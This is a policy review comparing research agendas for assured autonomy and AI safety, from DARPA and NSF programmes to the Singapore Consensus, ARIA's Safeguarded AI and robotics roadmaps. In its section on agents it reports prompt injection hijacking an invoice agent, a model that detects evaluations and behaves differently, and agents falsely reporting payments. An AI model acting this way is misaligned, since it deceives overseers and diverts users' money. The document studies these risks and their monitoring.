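The programme description in the solicitation does not cite the 2020 report or any other agenda for assured autonomy. "Learning-enabled" was DARPA's term, and the demand for explicit assumptions about the environment resembles DARPA's conditional evidence. But the solicitation also describes the risk of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" and calls for ways to reverse-engineer the internal logic of trained models. Those concerns come from research on the safety of machine learning, which developed largely apart from the certification of aircraft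 and vehicles. Open Philanthropy filed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

The money nevertheless went mostly to researchers already working on assured autonomy. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) report in *Science of Safe AI* that most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. Pennsylvania and Berkeley, which had both been on DARPA's teams, each took part in two of the 11 first-round projects. One likely reason is that the solicitation required end-to-end evidence, which people who build and verify physical machines were best placed to provide.

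The evidence that the 2020 report led to the programme is therefore weak. NSF had paid for the report and would have known of it, and both documents called for engineers to state the conditions under which a safety argument holds, but that idea was already common in formal methods. The programme did not include the report's more unusual proposals, such as the network of institutes and the close involvement of social scientists. The philanthropic grant is a simpler explanation, because it gave NSF a partner with a specific concern and part of the money.

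Alur and colleagues wrote their own agenda after a one-day workshop in Philadelphia in February 2025, where invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models joined the programme's investigators. The agenda covers chatbots as well as robots, and it brings back attacks and defences, which the solicitation had excluded. The participants wanted a specification language that can express both absolute and statistical rules, for example that a drone never touches the ceiling and that it identifies people correctly 99 per cent of the time. Topcu and colleagues had already asked in 2020 for ways to combine the two kinds of guarantee.

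Workshop participants argued that government should pay for this work because AI companies find it hard to make money from safety and so give it lower priority. That is plausible for general theory, which competitors could use for free, but less convincing for a robotaxi company, which loses its permit or its passengers if its cars are dangerous. The argument also came mostly from academics who would apply for the grants.

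### The institutes that do exist

The Institute for Assured Autonomy at Johns Hopkins University resembles one node of the proposed network. The university's Applied Physics Laboratory and engineering school set it up with $30 million from the university president's office (Johns Hopkins APL, 2024), more than NSF planned for the entire Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program.

The institute did not result from the 2020 report, since Johns Hopkins APL was already describing it by early October 2020 as a national centre of excellence with ten seed-funded projects. The institute may have influenced the report, because Ashley Llorens, one of the seven workshop organisers, worked at APL.

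Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins researchers advance AI and autonomous machines* (2021) describes $6.5 million of research over two years, on subjects almost as broad as the 2020 report's. They include traffic management for aircraft, robots in hospitals, privacy, resistance to attacks and policy for self-driving vehicles. This suggests that one university can bring together many of the disciplines that Topcu and colleagues wanted. The network's other jobs are harder for a single university to do. One that depends on research contracts from government and industry is not an obviously neutral source of information for the public, and its own laboratory cannot connect researchers across the country as a network could.

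Johns Hopkins did receive federal money for education in assured autonomy. HigherGov's *Assured Autonomy CyberCorps Scholarship*, an entry in a database of public contracts and grants, records a $1.5 million NSF award to the university in May 2022 that has since grown to $3.3 million. The award pays for training that connects cybersecurity with AI. The 2020 report had suggested that a trained workforce might be the most important need, but the NSF funded this training through an existing cybersecurity scholarship scheme rather than a new programme for autonomy.

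NSF's National AI Research Institutes are closer to a network in form, since the agency funds multiple institutes with different themes, but they were not designed around assurance. In March 2026 the New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, was still asking NSF to create one for safety-critical uses of neuro-symbolic AI, the combination of neural networks and explicit rules that DARPA's ANSR programme is also testing. The think tank estimated that the institute would cost $80 million to $100 million over five years, four or five times as much as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

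### Two standards of evidence

The National Academies published their study on 22 October 2025. Its committee looked at machine learning in physical systems such as cars, medical robots and the power grid, where a failure can injure people or damage property. Its central finding is that machine learning specialists and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and rarely talk to each other.

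Safety engineers and machine learning researchers start from different kinds of specification. Safety engineers work from written requirements, but the National Academies point out that the specification for a learned component is its training examples. Machine learning researchers then usually judge the component by its average score on a fixed set of test examples.

To illustrate the gap, the committee notes that the best image classifier it cites is right 97 per cent of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while safety engineers commonly expect an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough because a classifier's error rate is the share of images it labels wrongly, including harmless confusions between breeds of dog, while engineers normally count dangerous failures per hour of operation.

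The gap remains even after converting the units. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a classifier that is wrong 3 per cent of the time makes 1,080 errors an hour. To keep dangerous failures to one in a billion hours, only about one error in a trillion could cause harm. Better training alone is very unlikely to achieve this. The committee concluded that engineers have to design the rest of the system to remain safe with a component that is often wrong, for instance by adding radar or by making the component report when its confidence is low.

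An average can also favour the wrong component. Suppose one detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in clear air and 20 per cent in fog, and another misses 2 per cent in clear air and 4 per cent in fog. If 1 per cent of the test images show fog, the first misses 1.2 per cent overall and the second 2.0 per cent, so the first would rank higher on the benchmark. In a coastal town where half the winter mornings are foggy, the first would miss an average of 10.5 per cent over all winter mornings and the second 3 per cent. The first misses fewer pedestrians overall only where fog makes up less than about 6 per cent of the driving.

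The National Academies therefore want benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and record how severe the harm could be in each. A developer would have to keep the risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, below a limit across a range of possible mixtures of scenarios. The committee acknowledges that a component built for every mixture may be very cautious and perform worse on ordinary days, as the second detector does in clear air. It suggests switching between models as conditions change, which would help if the system can reliably detect fog.

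### Making a model report its doubts

Two of the committee's ten research gaps concern uncertainty. Conformal prediction is an existing example of what the committee has in mind. The software gives a set of labels instead of just one, and the set should contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent.

To build the sets, engineers put aside perhaps 1,000 labelled images that the network has not seen. For each image, they record the probability that the network gave to the correct label. They choose a threshold that about 99 per cent of those probabilities exceed. For every new image, the software reports all the labels whose probabilities are above the threshold. A clear photograph may produce only "plastic bag", while a blurred one may produce both "plastic bag" and "child", and the car can slow down without deciding between them.

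The guarantee is an average over images like the 1,000 the engineers set aside, so it may not hold on a foggy street if those images came from sunny ones. It can also hold overall while failing for a small group, such as children in pushchairs. The method is simplest for labels, but a car has to predict where every vehicle and cyclist around it will go in the next few seconds. The committee found no general way to represent uncertainty about such complicated predictions, or to check that the stated uncertainty is right.

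### What the 2025 agenda repeats

The committee credits DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme with a "pivotal role" in verifying systems that use machine learning. But it judged that the methods were still orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use at the end of 2024, because researchers had tested them on small networks and tiny images. Many of the proofs also covered slight changes to individual pixels rather than conditions that real cameras face, such as rain. The table compares all ten research gaps with the 2020 workshop report.

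| Research gap in 2025 | Closest request in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Tools for specifying and collecting training data | Partly: precise requirements, but little about data |
| Benchmark data sets for safety-critical learning | Yes: benchmarks and test facilities |
| Learning algorithms for changing scenarios | No specific request, though the report stressed open environments |
| Preventing a model from learning misleading correlations | None |
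| Explaining predictions on a large scale | Partly: the ability to trace the cause of a failure |
| Representing uncertainty about complex predictions | None |
| Calibrating that uncertainty | None |
| Verification that works on larger systems, and alternatives to it | Yes: new verification methods |
| Evaluating whole systems throughout their life | Yes: assurance that engineers renew as the context changes |
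| Metrics and guardrails for particular tasks | Partly: measures of progress and checks during operation |

Three of the ten repeat earlier requests fairly directly, and another three do in part. The new ones are mostly about how learning works, which reflects the committee's membership and its narrower subject. For example, a network that learns to recognise ambulances from pictures taken outside hospitals may rely on the building in the background, and testing it on more pictures of the same kind would not reveal this. The 2020 report treated the network more as a component to check and contain.

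The National Academies repeat Topcu and colleagues more closely outside the ten gaps. Both ask for graduate courses that cross disciplines, for test sites and for closer contact between communities. The National Academies also want a publicly funded, independent body to collect reports of crashes and near misses and publish safety analyses. This is a more definite version of the objective source of information that the network was supposed to provide. Their model for a national effort is the cyber-physical systems initiative of the early 2000s, which NITRD had also urged and which led to programmes at NSF and DARPA.

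Topcu and colleagues wanted regulators to take calculated risks, whereas the 2025 committee wanted manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is safe enough before wide use begins, with something like a driving test in varied light and weather. A regulator could reconcile the two positions by allowing a small fleet first and treating its record as part of the demonstration, but would still have to judge how strong that evidence is.

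The study also leaves out much of the 2020 agenda. The National Academies put cybersecurity and a full treatment of people's role outside its scope. The narrower scope made the research gaps easier to state precisely, and a team could start on most of them immediately. However, the study does not rank the gaps or give dates or costs, so it has some of the weaknesses of the earlier report.

The two agendas are also not fully independent evidence of what the field needs. Llorens, by then at Microsoft, sat on the 2025 committee. Open Philanthropy funded the study and had helped to fund Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. That programme had awarded grants to the University of Pennsylvania, the home institution of the committee's chair, George Pappas. The study did pass the Academies' usual review by outside experts. It appeared well over two years after NSF's solicitation, so it could not have prompted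 that spending, and no new programme can yet be traced to it.

### Federal plans and budgets

The first federal plan for AI research, in 2016, made the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies, and the 2019 update kept it. The Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) also includes AI safety among its priorities. It came out in May 2023, more than two months after the solicitation for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so NSF was not responding to that edition. An official could have cited either earlier edition to justify the programme, but both were broad enough to justify many others.

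In April 2025, the next administration asked the public how a new version of the plan could secure America's position as the "unrivaled world leader in AI", according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). The White House then promised in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that it would publish a new version. The action plan also called for a research programme on AI interpretability involving DARPA and NSF, which kept safety research in federal policy as one means of staying ahead in AI.

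Later statements have the same emphasis. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that AI and quantum computing came first in the research priorities for fiscal year 2027. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, reduced the action plan to three priorities, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. Assurance is not one of the three, although foreign buyers may well ask for evidence that an American robot is safe.

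The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) gives autonomy more prominence. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that "artificial intelligence and autonomy" is one of 15 technology areas the country intends to lead, and one of three battlefield priorities. If money for assurance follows, it may come through defence again.

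By the 2025 and 2026 budgets, there was little dedicated civilian spending on assurance to cut. The robotics initiative had closed in 2022, and the last planned money for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was for fiscal year 2024. Assurance researchers now depend more on general robotics and computing programmes, where a cut would affect them without being listed as a cut to assurance. Funding through general programmes also makes it hard to calculate how much the government spends on assurance, an analysis that NITRD's groups had wanted from the 2020 workshops.

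In March 2026, the New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* proposed $1.5 billion over five years for safety-critical neuro-symbolic AI, with NITRD helping to coordinate the spending. It also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology convene working groups on how to evaluate such systems. The proposed amount is 75 times what NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and all of it would go to one technical approach.

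## Agendas for software agents and general-purpose AI, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent is a general-purpose model, usually a large language model, that carries out tasks in several steps by using other software, such as email, databases and payment systems. Companies deployed many more agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy. An agent fits the definition of an autonomous system as well as a robotaxi does. But most older assurance methods were designed for machines that do one kind of job in one kind of place, and an agent may do several kinds of job in many settings.

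### What changes with a general-purpose agent

Consider an agent that pays a company's invoices. It compares each invoice with the order, makes the payment and answers suppliers' emails.

The invoice agent's operating environment has no fixed boundary. A robotaxi company can keep its cars on the surface streets of Phoenix, but the invoice agent has to read whatever arrives. An email may contain hidden instructions to pay somebody else, an attack called prompt injection. The environment also grows whenever the company using the agent connects it to another program.

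Nobody can completely specify what the agent should do, either. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Sifakis (2026) calls a system technical if engineers can define its correct output mathematically. Checking that a temperature is below 24 degrees and paying the amount on an order are both technical in this sense. Writing a suitable reply to an angry supplier is not, and two reviewers may disagree about the result. Sifakis also doubts that anyone can measure what share of possible requests a set of tests covers, because a small change of wording can alter a request's meaning.

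Developers also replace the underlying model often. Suppose the agent pays 100 invoices a day and the company switches to a new model every 60 days. If the agent makes no errors in those 6,000 payments, the formula RAND used for car mileage gives 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below 1 in 2,000, and the count restarts with the next model. An agent with a memory can change even without a new model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which particular incidents in an agent's experience weakened its safety training. The FAA would class such an agent as learning AI, which the agency may need new regulations to approve.

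Tests of an AI model can also mislead because the model, unlike a brake, may detect a test and behave differently. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude 4.6's output often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developers' intentions. The RAND formula assumes that trials resemble real use, so thousands of trials without a failure may reveal little about what a model that behaves differently under test will do with real money.

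### The Singapore Consensus

The broadest research agenda for software agents and general-purpose AI came from a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, held in Singapore on 26 April 2025. Eight researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). They drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, and on priorities already published by AI companies, public bodies and academics. All the participants could comment, and the writers revised the draft several times.

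The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of government safety institutes. The companies building the technology were therefore much better represented than at the US workshops of 2019 and 2020. However, the writers sought broad agreement, which can exclude a contentious topic even if it is important.

Song and colleagues divide the research into three parts. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm could be, for example how much money a hijacked invoice agent could steal. Development covers specifying, building and verifying the system. Control covers monitoring it after deployment and intervening when necessary. A filter that blocks payments above £10,000 falls under development if engineers consider it part of the system, and under control otherwise.

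Their sources do not include the defence, aviation or workshop agendas for assured autonomy, but the two fields share many subjects.

| Subject | Assured-autonomy agendas | Singapore Consensus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Precise, testable statements | Specification and validation, including conflicts between users |
| Formal verification | Proofs about components and controllers | Proofs about AI-written code and containment; not yet about the behaviour of the most advanced models |
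| Assurance cases | Central | Included, as "safety cases" |
| Operation | Run-time assurance | Monitoring, overrides and off-switches |
| Several systems together | Emergent behaviour | Failures among interacting agents |
| Inside the model | Mostly explaining failures | A large programme on interpretability |
| Systems that resist control | Little or nothing | A separate research area |

The vocabulary also matches. Song and colleagues define specification, validation and verification as systems engineers do, and treat assurance as the broader process that needs all three. Since their sources were different, the match is modest evidence that the older framework suits the newer problem, although both groups may have learned the terms from the same textbooks.

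Run-time assurance, an older method, appears to conflict with the consensus. Song and colleagues cite Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller generally needs to be at least as complex as the system it controls. A braking monitor can be much simpler than the network it overrides because it watches only a few quantities and braking is usually safe. An invoice agent has no such short list of quantities to watch and no action that is usually safe, but the company can restrict it to approved suppliers and to the amounts on matching orders. A short program can then check every payment, though a person has to approve each new supplier.

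Restrictions like this make the agent less general. Song and colleagues consider generality, autonomy and intelligence the three properties that make a system hard to control. By their account, a self-driving car better than any human driver would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it can only drive. That helps explain why the assured-autonomy agendas gave so little attention to systems that resist their operators.

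The 2026 edition followed a second conference, held in May with participants from 13 countries. Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They explicitly excluded self-driving cars as narrow systems, but they added a companion report on agents with ten principles, several of which come from older engineering. The first is least privilege, giving an agent only the access it needs. Another is runtime assurance. One example of it is IBM's proposal to run auxiliary agents beside the main one, so that people do not have to rely on the main agent's reports about itself.

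A trusted fallback is harder to find for an agent than for a vehicle. If someone stops the invoice agent after it pays a bill but before it records the payment, it may pay the bill again when it restarts. The companion report therefore recommends ways of reversing actions as well as stopping them, such as grouping an agent's actions into units that people can undo together, which Google Cloud has proposed. A transfer cannot be recovered this way once a thief has withdrawn the money, so payments have to be checked before they are made.

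Asking a person to approve every action an agent takes is an unreliable check. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, someone who reviews 100 a day will see a wrong one about every ten days, and by then may have stopped reading them. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both identify this approval fatigue as a weakness. Bengio and colleagues describe growing support for sending people only the riskier decisions.

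### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme set out to get stronger guarantees than monitoring can offer. Its budget is £59 million, according to the *Safeguarded AI* web page of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder. The work began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The original plan had three main elements. A mathematical world model would describe the system's surroundings. A specification would state which outcomes are acceptable, for instance by limiting how much the AI could raise the probability of a harm compared with doing nothing. A proof certificate would show that the AI's proposed controller meets the specification in the modelled world. A "gatekeeper" would let the controller operate only if the certificate passed a check. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so engineers could use a small, trusted checker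 without trusting the AI that wrote the proof.

For example, suppose a neural network controls a stormwater tank 5 metres deep and decides every hour how much to drain. The world model says that rain adds at most 0.5 metres an hour, and that rain and drainage are steady within the hour. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If the level is *x* at the start of an hour and the network drains *u*, the level at the end is at most *x* + 0.5 − *u*. It stays within 5 metres if

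$$u \ge x - 4.5$$

The certificate only has to show that the network drains at least this much at every level between 4.5 and 5 metres. If the level is within the limit at the start of an hour, it will then be within the limit at the end, and the same holds for every later hour. Checking this one-hour condition therefore replaces testing every possible sequence of weather.

ARIA had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for a team that would train AI models to do this kind of work. Its call for proposals (ARIA, 2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025. Close to that deadline, David Dalrymple, then the programme director, stopped the selection. He wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that general models would soon gain many of the necessary skills anyway, and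 that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

The £18 million went to software tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA also made cybersecurity the main application and cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects continue. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

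An earlier DARPA programme provides good precedent for this. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA's work also has some continuity with the British programmes on autonomous systems. Its *Funded projects* page lists Radu Calinescu, who led the public programme's resilience node, as head of an active project on modelling and verifying systems whose behaviour involves chance.

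In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a further reason for the change. The founders had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient. This is a large change in what success would mean, because a gatekeeper would have constrained the most powerful AI systems, while a verified firewall only protects a water company against people who use them.

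### Proofs and the world they describe

A proof about a controller is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. A full tank that drains 0.5 metres in an hour will overflow if a storm adds 0.8 metres in that time, even if every step of the proof is correct.

Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, confidence depends on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools to help people audit them, for instance by searching for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. An engineer who sees the figure of 0.5 metres written down can compare it with rainfall records. The other part of the reply is to check during operation that observations still agree with the model, much as DARPA's monitors checked the conditions attached to evidence.

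A rain gauge could quickly show that the storm exceeds 0.5 metres an hour, but the warning is useful only if the tank has room left. The designers could instead prove that the level never passes 4.7 metres in the modelled weather. An hour of rain at 0.8 metres would then bring the tank to 5 metres at most, and the operators would have that hour to respond. The reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide, without a proof, that 0.8 metres an hour is the worst surprise worth planning for.

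The move to cybersecurity helps more than either measure, because much of what a firewall handles is code and message formats with exact definitions. A proof could show that the firewall passes only messages from computers on an approved list. The proof would not help if an attacker had taken over one of those computers.

The world model for an agent that deals with people would have to cover what a supplier means by an email, and nobody knows how to write such a model. Song and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave. They suggested extracting parts of what a model has learned and turning them into verified code. For example, an AI could write a program that matches invoices to orders, and engineers could prove the program correct, but reading a crumpled invoice would still need a neural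 network.

### A roadmap for robots

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands from 10 to 14 June 2024. The attendees, about 30 in all, were specialists in formal methods and in building robots and software agents, two communities that usually meet separately. Almost all came from European universities. The list of names includes one company employee and nobody from a regulator. Colin Paterson, a co-author of York's AMLAS method, took part. One of the 11 case studies was an underwater vehicle from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme.

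In another case study, a spacecraft has to grasp a piece of debris with a robotic arm. Researchers wrote 20 formal requirements for an existing system, such as where to grip and how hard. Their monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. But some requirements that the system seemed to meet in simulation exposed the limits of the physical hardware. Farrell and colleagues call this the reality gap, and it is the same weakness as an inaccurate world model.

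According to Farrell and colleagues, researchers still do not know how to turn results about a single neural network into guarantees for a whole system, or how to combine proofs, simulations and physical tests into one convincing argument. Topcu and colleagues had raised both problems in 2020. The newer workshop gave more attention to how engineers should organise the software. One common design repeatedly monitors the system, analyses the data, plans and acts. Another explicitly represents the machine's beliefs, goals and intentions. In a mine-inspection drone, the first could detect a lost signal and adjust the flight, while the second could record why the drone turned back. Farrell and colleagues want to combine the two designs so that a machine can adapt and its designers can still explain its decisions.

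To make the roadmap, the participants split into three groups and filled in a template with the future they wanted, how to reach it and the milestones on the way. The organisers merged the answers and added deliverables.

| Period | Deliverables |
|---|---|
| 0–10 years | Benchmark case studies; standard terminology; scoring rubrics; templates for evidence |
| 10–20 years | Languages for stating what each component guarantees; automatic generation of monitors; reusable assurance-case patterns; tools that work together |
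| More than 20 years | Systems that monitor and verify themselves; broad acceptance by regulators; certified combinations of neural networks and symbolic reasoning |

No person or organisation is responsible for any of these. Some of the dates also look late. AMLAS has provided argument templates since 2021, and DARPA asked in 2017 for tools that turn assumptions into monitors automatically. The participants may have meant mature tools that work across many industries, but the roadmap does not define how mature they must be. Farrell and colleagues write that the roadmap needs more clearly defined deliverables and call their list a starting point.

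### A roadmap for automated laboratories

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) covers a much shorter period, only two years, because its 28 authors expected a longer plan to be obsolete before anyone could act on it. The roadmap concerns laboratories in which AI agents choose experiments and robots carry them out. The US Department of Energy sponsored the work, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory published it in July 2026.

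They argue that AI can now produce possible discoveries faster than scientists can verify them. Their example is an automated laboratory that reported dozens of new materials. Many were ordered versions of known disordered materials, and one had been in the training data. The software's analysis of crystal structures also fell below the standard a human expert would accept. The robots had worked correctly, but the people running the laboratory had treated their output as discoveries without checking it independently.

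An agent can also reason correctly from a mistaken picture of the world. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues therefore want laboratories to check any high-consequence action against measurements that the agent does not control. A run-time monitor with its own radar protects a vehicle in the same way. Because models change, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also propose that laboratories record the exact model version behind each result, and test and retire models as they do instruments.

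The group had published 14 milestones in 2025. A year later it scored them itself and added four on verification and safety.

| Area | Due in the first year | Due in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and computing | Common instrument interfaces (partly achieved) | Workflows across institutions (partly achieved); shared computing (open); national instrument framework (open) |
| Data | Automatic descriptions of data (partly achieved) | Shared data network (open); fast processing with records of AI use (partly achieved) |
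| Coordination by agents | Layers of agents, with verification (partly achieved) | Knowledge shared between facilities (open) |
| Interfaces between agents | Standards across vendors (reframed) | Secure coordination in under a second (open); agents that find each other (partly achieved) |
| Education | National consortium (open) | Virtual laboratories and new assessments (open) |
| Trust and verification | Checks throughout an experiment's life (new); reproducibility benchmark (new) | None |
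| Safety and governance | Screening before a digital design becomes a physical experiment (new) | Identities and rules for agents across institutions (new) |

None of the original 14 was complete. Six were partly achieved, seven were open, and one needed rewriting because it named particular communication protocols and the industry settled on others within a year. That supports choosing a short horizon, at least for software. Regulatory acceptance takes longer, so the robotics roadmap's 20-year view may be realistic for certification.

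The scoring lets readers see where the plan has failed, which few of the earlier agendas allow. It would be more useful if outsiders had done the scoring and if every milestone had a test for completion. For example, "Verification and validation across the lifecycle" is due in the first year, but it would be hard to tell when it was finished.

Like the robotics roadmap, this one does not assign responsibility for its milestones. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe them as community commitments that any programme can adopt. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme on AI for science, has working groups on similar subjects, but this overlap does not oblige them to meet the roadmap's deadlines.

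### What an agent knows

Sifakis argues that tests of behaviour are not enough for agents like these. Behavioural properties, such as safety and security, concern what goes into a system and what comes out. Cognitive properties concern how an agent uses its knowledge, goals and rules to reach a decision. If an agent asserts that the Earth is flat, the sentence alone does not show whether it is lying or mistaken. Sifakis calls agent *x* dishonest about statement *p* if

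$$\text{says}(x, p) \;\wedge\; \text{knows}(x, \neg p)$$

That is, it asserts *p* while its knowledge base contains the information that *p* is false. Similarly, he holds that an agent that runs a red light has knowingly broken the law only if its knowledge base includes the prohibition. Engineers could apply such definitions to agents that store their knowledge explicitly, where people can inspect it.

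The distinction also affects ordinary testing. Sifakis cites simulations in which AI drivers coped with a difficult scenario but not with an easier version of it. A car that gets through a busy intersection, for example, may fail after the testers remove some of the traffic. Engineers often assume this won't happen, which would be reasonable if the car used its knowledge consistently. Because it may not, they still need to run the easier tests after a car passes the hardest one.

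Suppose the invoice agent emails a supplier to say that a payment went through, although the bank rejected it. If the bank's system wrongly reported success, the agent was mistaken and engineers should repair the connection. If the rejection is in the agent's memory, the statement is dishonest by Sifakis's formula, and the company may need a different model. The email is the same in both cases, so Sifakis is right that it can't show which repair is needed.

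But the formula can also give the wrong answer, because "knows" means only that the knowledge base contains the entry. The rejection may be one entry among thousands, and the model may not have used it when writing the email. Engineers would also need evidence that the entry affected the decision before they could call the agent dishonest.

Further tests of behaviour can provide some of that evidence. Engineers could repeat the task many times and have the company's accountant ask about the payment too. If the agent regularly tells the accountant that the payment failed and the supplier that it succeeded, it is evidently using the entry but giving the supplier a false answer. If it tells both that the payment succeeded, it has probably missed the entry. Sifakis allows such reasoning, since he accepts justified inferences about an agent's internal processes as well as direct access to them.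 His own examples of inadequate tests, a driving test and a medical examination, are much less thorough.

Direct access would still help, but it is difficult because current models store much of their knowledge in their weights. Song and colleagues report that researchers can sometimes determine from inside a model what it assesses to be true. When they cannot, "honesty" has no workable definition. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute, because models have given logical arguments for answers that came from a hint. Sifakis acknowledges that assessing cognitive properties remains an open problem, and that an explicit knowledge base would not guarantee that its contents are true or that the system follows the rules in it.

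The company can protect its suppliers without solving that problem. A short program could block any email that reports a payment unless the bank's records confirm it, whether the agent is lying or mistaken. This works because a computer can check a payment against a record. It would not work for a promise to treat a supplier fairly, which depends much more on what the agent knows and how it weighs the supplier's interests.

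## What the roadmaps usually contain

The table below compares eight agendas published between 2014 and 2026. All eight describe the problems in enough detail for a researcher to choose a topic. They are less useful to a funder deciding which problems to support, or to an official who wants to know in three years whether anything has improved.

| Column | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Definition | A statement of what makes a system autonomous |
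| Challenges | A list of unsolved problems or of research that is needed |
| Use cases | Particular applications, described closely enough to show where the difficulty lies |
| Ranking | An order of importance or urgency among the research topics |
| Dates | A year or period for particular pieces of work |
| Targets | Results that an outsider could judge as met or missed |
| Owners | An organisation responsible for each main task |
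| Costs | An estimate of what the research would cost |
| Review | A date for checking progress or revising the agenda |

"Part" means that an agenda does this loosely or for only some of its topics. A question mark means that the entry is doubtful.

| Agenda | Definition | Challenges | Use cases | Ranking | Dates | Targets | Owners | Costs | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 2014 | Part | Yes | Part? | Part | No | No | Part | No | No |
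| Department of Defense, 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2016 | Part | Yes | Yes? | Part? | Part | No? | Part? | No? | No? |
| Topcu and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Part | No | No |
| FAA, 2024 | No | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Part |
| National Academies, 2025 | No | Yes | Part | No | No | No | No | No | No |
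| Farrell and colleagues, 2026 | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Part | No | No | No | No |
| Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Part | No | No | Part |

Most of the doubtful entries are for the British review. Its timeline forecasts when technologies and assurance processes will arrive, but doesn't schedule the research. The review also calls its topics priorities without clearly ranking them. The foundation that commissioned it was the obvious owner, at least for the parts it chose to fund.

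### Common and missing elements

Every agenda lists challenges, and seven of the eight describe applications at least in part. Definitions are less consistent. The National Research Council wrote about "increasingly autonomous" systems, defining autonomy as a matter of degree. Farrell and colleagues borrow a list of eight capabilities that circularly defines autonomy as the ability to act autonomously. The FAA defines artificial intelligence but not autonomy, and the National Academies define a safety-critical system.

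Ferreira da Silva and colleagues define autonomy by levels, which is the most practical definition for planning because a milestone can specify the level it concerns. A "tool" carries out well-defined tasks under supervision, an "analyst" works within limits that people set, and a "scientist" proposes its own hypotheses.

None of the eight roadmaps appears to estimate costs, and none fully ranks its topics. The FAA partly ranks its work on AI used as a safety tool. It puts analysing flight data for early signs of accidents first and improving software development and testing second, and leaves automated review of compliance reports for the longer term. It does not rank its research on making AI itself safe in the same way, except that it puts systems that keep learning while in service last.

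The FAA's roadmap is also the closest to a working plan. Its schedule has 21 entries, of which 11 have a calendar quarter, four are ongoing and six have no date. Most of the dated entries are documents or studies that the agency can produce or commission. One undated entry is a proposed standard for testing learned software by its inputs and outputs alone. The FAA let the standards organisations decide which of them would write it.

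The FAA gets only "part" for targets in the table because an outsider can check whether it published a paper on time, but not whether aircraft software became easier to assure as a result. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also get "part", mainly because one of their milestones requires agents to coordinate securely in less than a second. Most of their other milestones have no such threshold.

Both documents also include a promise of revisions but no date for them. The FAA's schedule has no date later than the second quarter of 2026. The European regulator has missed its annual amendments, so even a fixed interval may not help much.

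### Recurring problems

Some problems appear throughout the period: how to write requirements that someone can test, how to describe an environment with no clear limits, how to get evidence about software that learns, and how to keep that evidence valid once the system is in use. But the same heading can cover different work. In 2015, the defence working group took better requirements to mean more precise sentences. Ten years later, the National Academies wanted tools for specifying how much training data a component needs and how varied the data must be. That "requirements" appears again is therefore weak evidence that nobody made progress on the earlier problem.

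Several agendas also cover cooperation between people and machines, but they disagree about where it belongs. The FAA treats it as ordinary human factors work unless the AI creates a risk that other automation would not. The National Academies want benchmark data for software that models what its user knows, because a safe machine may still cause an accident if its operator misunderstands what it is doing.

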